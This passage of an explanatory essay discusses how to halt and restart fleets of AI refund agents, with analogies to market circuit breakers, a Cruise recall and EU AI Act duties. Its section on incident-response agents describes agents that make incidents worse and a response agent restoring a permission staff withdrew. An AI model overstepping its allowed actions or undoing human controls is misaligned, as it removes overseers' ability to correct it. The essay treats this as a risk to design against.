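A sudden stop can leave tasks half done. An agent that has sent a refund but not yet recorded it could pay again when it restarts. Customers left waiting may also resend their requests, and repeat requests are what expose the missing check. The payment system should therefore let any payment already begun finish or fail cleanly, and record the outcome, before the agent can try again.

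Some services, such as driverless taxis, can't safely stop immediately. The company has to design a safe stopping procedure in advance, such as pulling over, and count the time it takes as part of the exposure time.

The agents also share the stop command. If it travels over the same network as their instructions, one fault can disable both. An attacker or careless employee with access to the command can shut down the whole fleet. A wrong measurement can also trigger an automatic stop for everyone, which is why the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (MWCB) Working Group recommended that a separate organisation maintain an independent calculation of the S&P 500, the index used to trigger trading halts.

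It makes sense to let many people stop the fleet but only a few restart it, because a mistaken stop may delay some of the retailer's refunds, whereas a mistaken restart resumes the harm.

### Halting everything, one group or one permission

The retailer doesn't have to halt every agent to stop duplicate refunds.

| Measure (illustrative) | Legitimate refunds delayed each minute | When it stops the harm |
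|---|---|---|
| Halt all 1,000 agents | 4,950 | Whatever the fault in the agents, if the halt works |
| Halt the 80 agents on the holiday rules | About 400 | Only if the fault is confined to them |
| Withdraw permission for second refunds | 10 | Only if every wrong payment is a second refund |

If each delayed refund costs the retailer $1 in extra customer service, halting everything costs about $5,000 a minute. The fault costs $20,000 a minute, so halting is worthwhile if the chance that the fault is real exceeds about 25 percent. Withdrawing the one permission costs $10 a minute, so that is worthwhile if the chance exceeds 0.05 percent. The retailer can therefore take a narrow measure on much weaker evidence, before anyone is sure that the cause is shared.

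But a narrow restriction may miss part of the fault. If the agents are also paying strangers, withdrawing their permission to issue second refunds won't stop those payments. When nobody knows what the agents are doing wrong, the retailer should halt them all, then restore whatever it can show is safe.

Stock exchanges can pause trading in a single stock after a sharp price move or halt the whole market. According to Law360's *March Trading Halts May Complicate Securities Class Actions*, single-stock pauses affected over 28 percent of listed stocks in March 2020, compared with 1.4 percent in January. When one event affects a whole system, many narrow halts can together have the effect of a broad one.

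Organisations whose agents share a platform need to agree beforehand who may halt what, because none of them governs the whole system.

### Recovering without causing another failure

After the payments stop, the retailer still has to find out what happened and make the fleet safe to restart.

1. **Revoke the credentials.** This prevents an agent that missed the stop command from paying again. The retailer should also revoke any tokens the agents could have found or created.
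2. **Preserve the records.** Staff should copy the logs, instructions, settings and agents' memories before restarting anything, because a restart may erase them.
3. **Find every affected case.** The search should start from when the gap appeared, not from the first alert. The refund agents may have been paying scattered duplicates for months, and the bank's records will show payments missing from the agents' logs.
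4. **Correct every copy.** This includes the 80 agents on the holiday rules and any backup that could bring back the old instructions. The retailer should check the running agents, not just the file.
5. **Restart in stages.** The breaker should be active from the first payment.

A 30-minute halt leaves a backlog of 150,000 requests, some of them repeats, which makes the restart harder. The retailer should merge repeated requests about the same order before passing them to the agents.

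US markets also reopen in steps. Since October 2020, stock-index futures have resumed trading five minutes before shares can, which gives traders an early idea of prices. Reopening needs practice too. While preparing for a test in 2019, the exchanges discovered they had different plans for opening the day after a 20 percent fall, and they later adopted a common procedure.

A hurried correction can cause another shared failure. Suppose a manager adds the rule "never refund an order twice". It stops the duplicates, but all 1,000 agents now also refuse legitimate second refunds, which customers request ten times a minute across the fleet, or 14,400 times a day. A quick fix that relies on a field left blank for older orders could do worse, because the agents might refuse all refunds on those orders.

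The retailer should therefore release the correction in stages, like any other change. It can wait if it has already withdrawn permission for second refunds, because the agents then cannot issue any more of them while staff test the new rule.

### Should AI agents respond to incidents?

A faster response would shorten every part of the exposure time, and some engineers want AI agents to provide it. *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* (Hochstein, 2026) discusses a proposal by Boris Tane, who has founded a company based on the idea. Tane argues that agents should investigate alerts, fix what they can, and call a person only when they meet something new.

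Hochstein, who writes about software reliability, expects this to work in many cases. He worries about the incident that the agents can't handle but try to fix anyway, with people getting involved only after the agents have made it worse. They then have to understand both the original fault and what the agents did, perhaps while the agents are still making changes.

His reasoning begins with *Ashby's law*, a principle of control theory which says that a controller must be complex itself to handle many different situations. AI agents may be complex enough to handle a wide range of incidents, but that complexity makes their behaviour hard for people to predict. He cites the attack on Hugging Face as evidence that agents may pursue a goal in ways no colleague would. He expects more advanced models to be even harder to understand.

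This is a forecast, and Hochstein gives no example of such an incident. People can make a failure worse too, as Knight's engineers did when they removed the working code. Tane could fairly reply that agents need only do better on average than a tired engineer at 3 a.m. If many companies used the same response agent, though, its worst case would matter more than its average performance, because its mistakes could affect all of them.

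At the retailer, a clerk might block second refunds, and a response agent might mistake the rejected payments for an outage and restore the permission. To avoid this, the retailer could let response agents search records, group the failures and propose a cause, which saves time without changing anything. It could also let them withdraw any permission on a short list. Only a person should be able to restore permissions, edit the rules or restart the fleet. Staff also need a way to shut out the response agents.

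### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act contains duties to halt, report and correct, but most apply only to "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring. Article 14 requires these systems to be designed so that a person can interrupt them with a stop button or similar procedure. Under Article 20, a provider that has reason to think its system breaks the Act must correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. Under Article 26, an organisation using a system must suspend it if the system may present a serious risk.

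Article 73 gives providers up to 15 days to report a serious incident after learning of it. The limit is 10 days if someone has died, and 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

These deadlines are long compared with a fleet that does its damage in half an hour, and most of the duties don't yet apply. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed the high-risk requirements to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others. The reporting duty is in a separate chapter, but it covers high-risk systems, so it probably has little practical effect before those dates.

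Since August 2025, Article 55 has separately required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the authorities without undue delay. This matters to companies like the retailer, which can't inspect or repair the model their agents share. But the article doesn't require the developer to warn every customer.

US vehicle recall law comes closer to requiring a company to correct a whole fleet. A manufacturer that identifies a safety defect must inform the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration within five working days, notify owners and provide a free remedy. The recall covers all vehicles with the defect, including those that have never failed, and the remedy can be a software update.

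In November 2023 the driverless taxi company Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars after one of its cars hit a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path, then dragged her while trying to pull over. According to Cruise's recall filing, the update made the cars stay stopped in such a case. But the Wuhan taxis caused trouble by stopping where they were, so no single way of stopping is safe in every situation.

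The retailer's refund fleet probably falls outside all these rules, because the retailer isn't a broker or a carmaker and customer refunds aren't on the EU's list of high-risk uses. If its agents leaked European customers' data, EU data protection law would generally require it to notify a regulator within 72 hours. But none of these laws would require the retailer to have a circuit breaker for agents that only paid customers twice.
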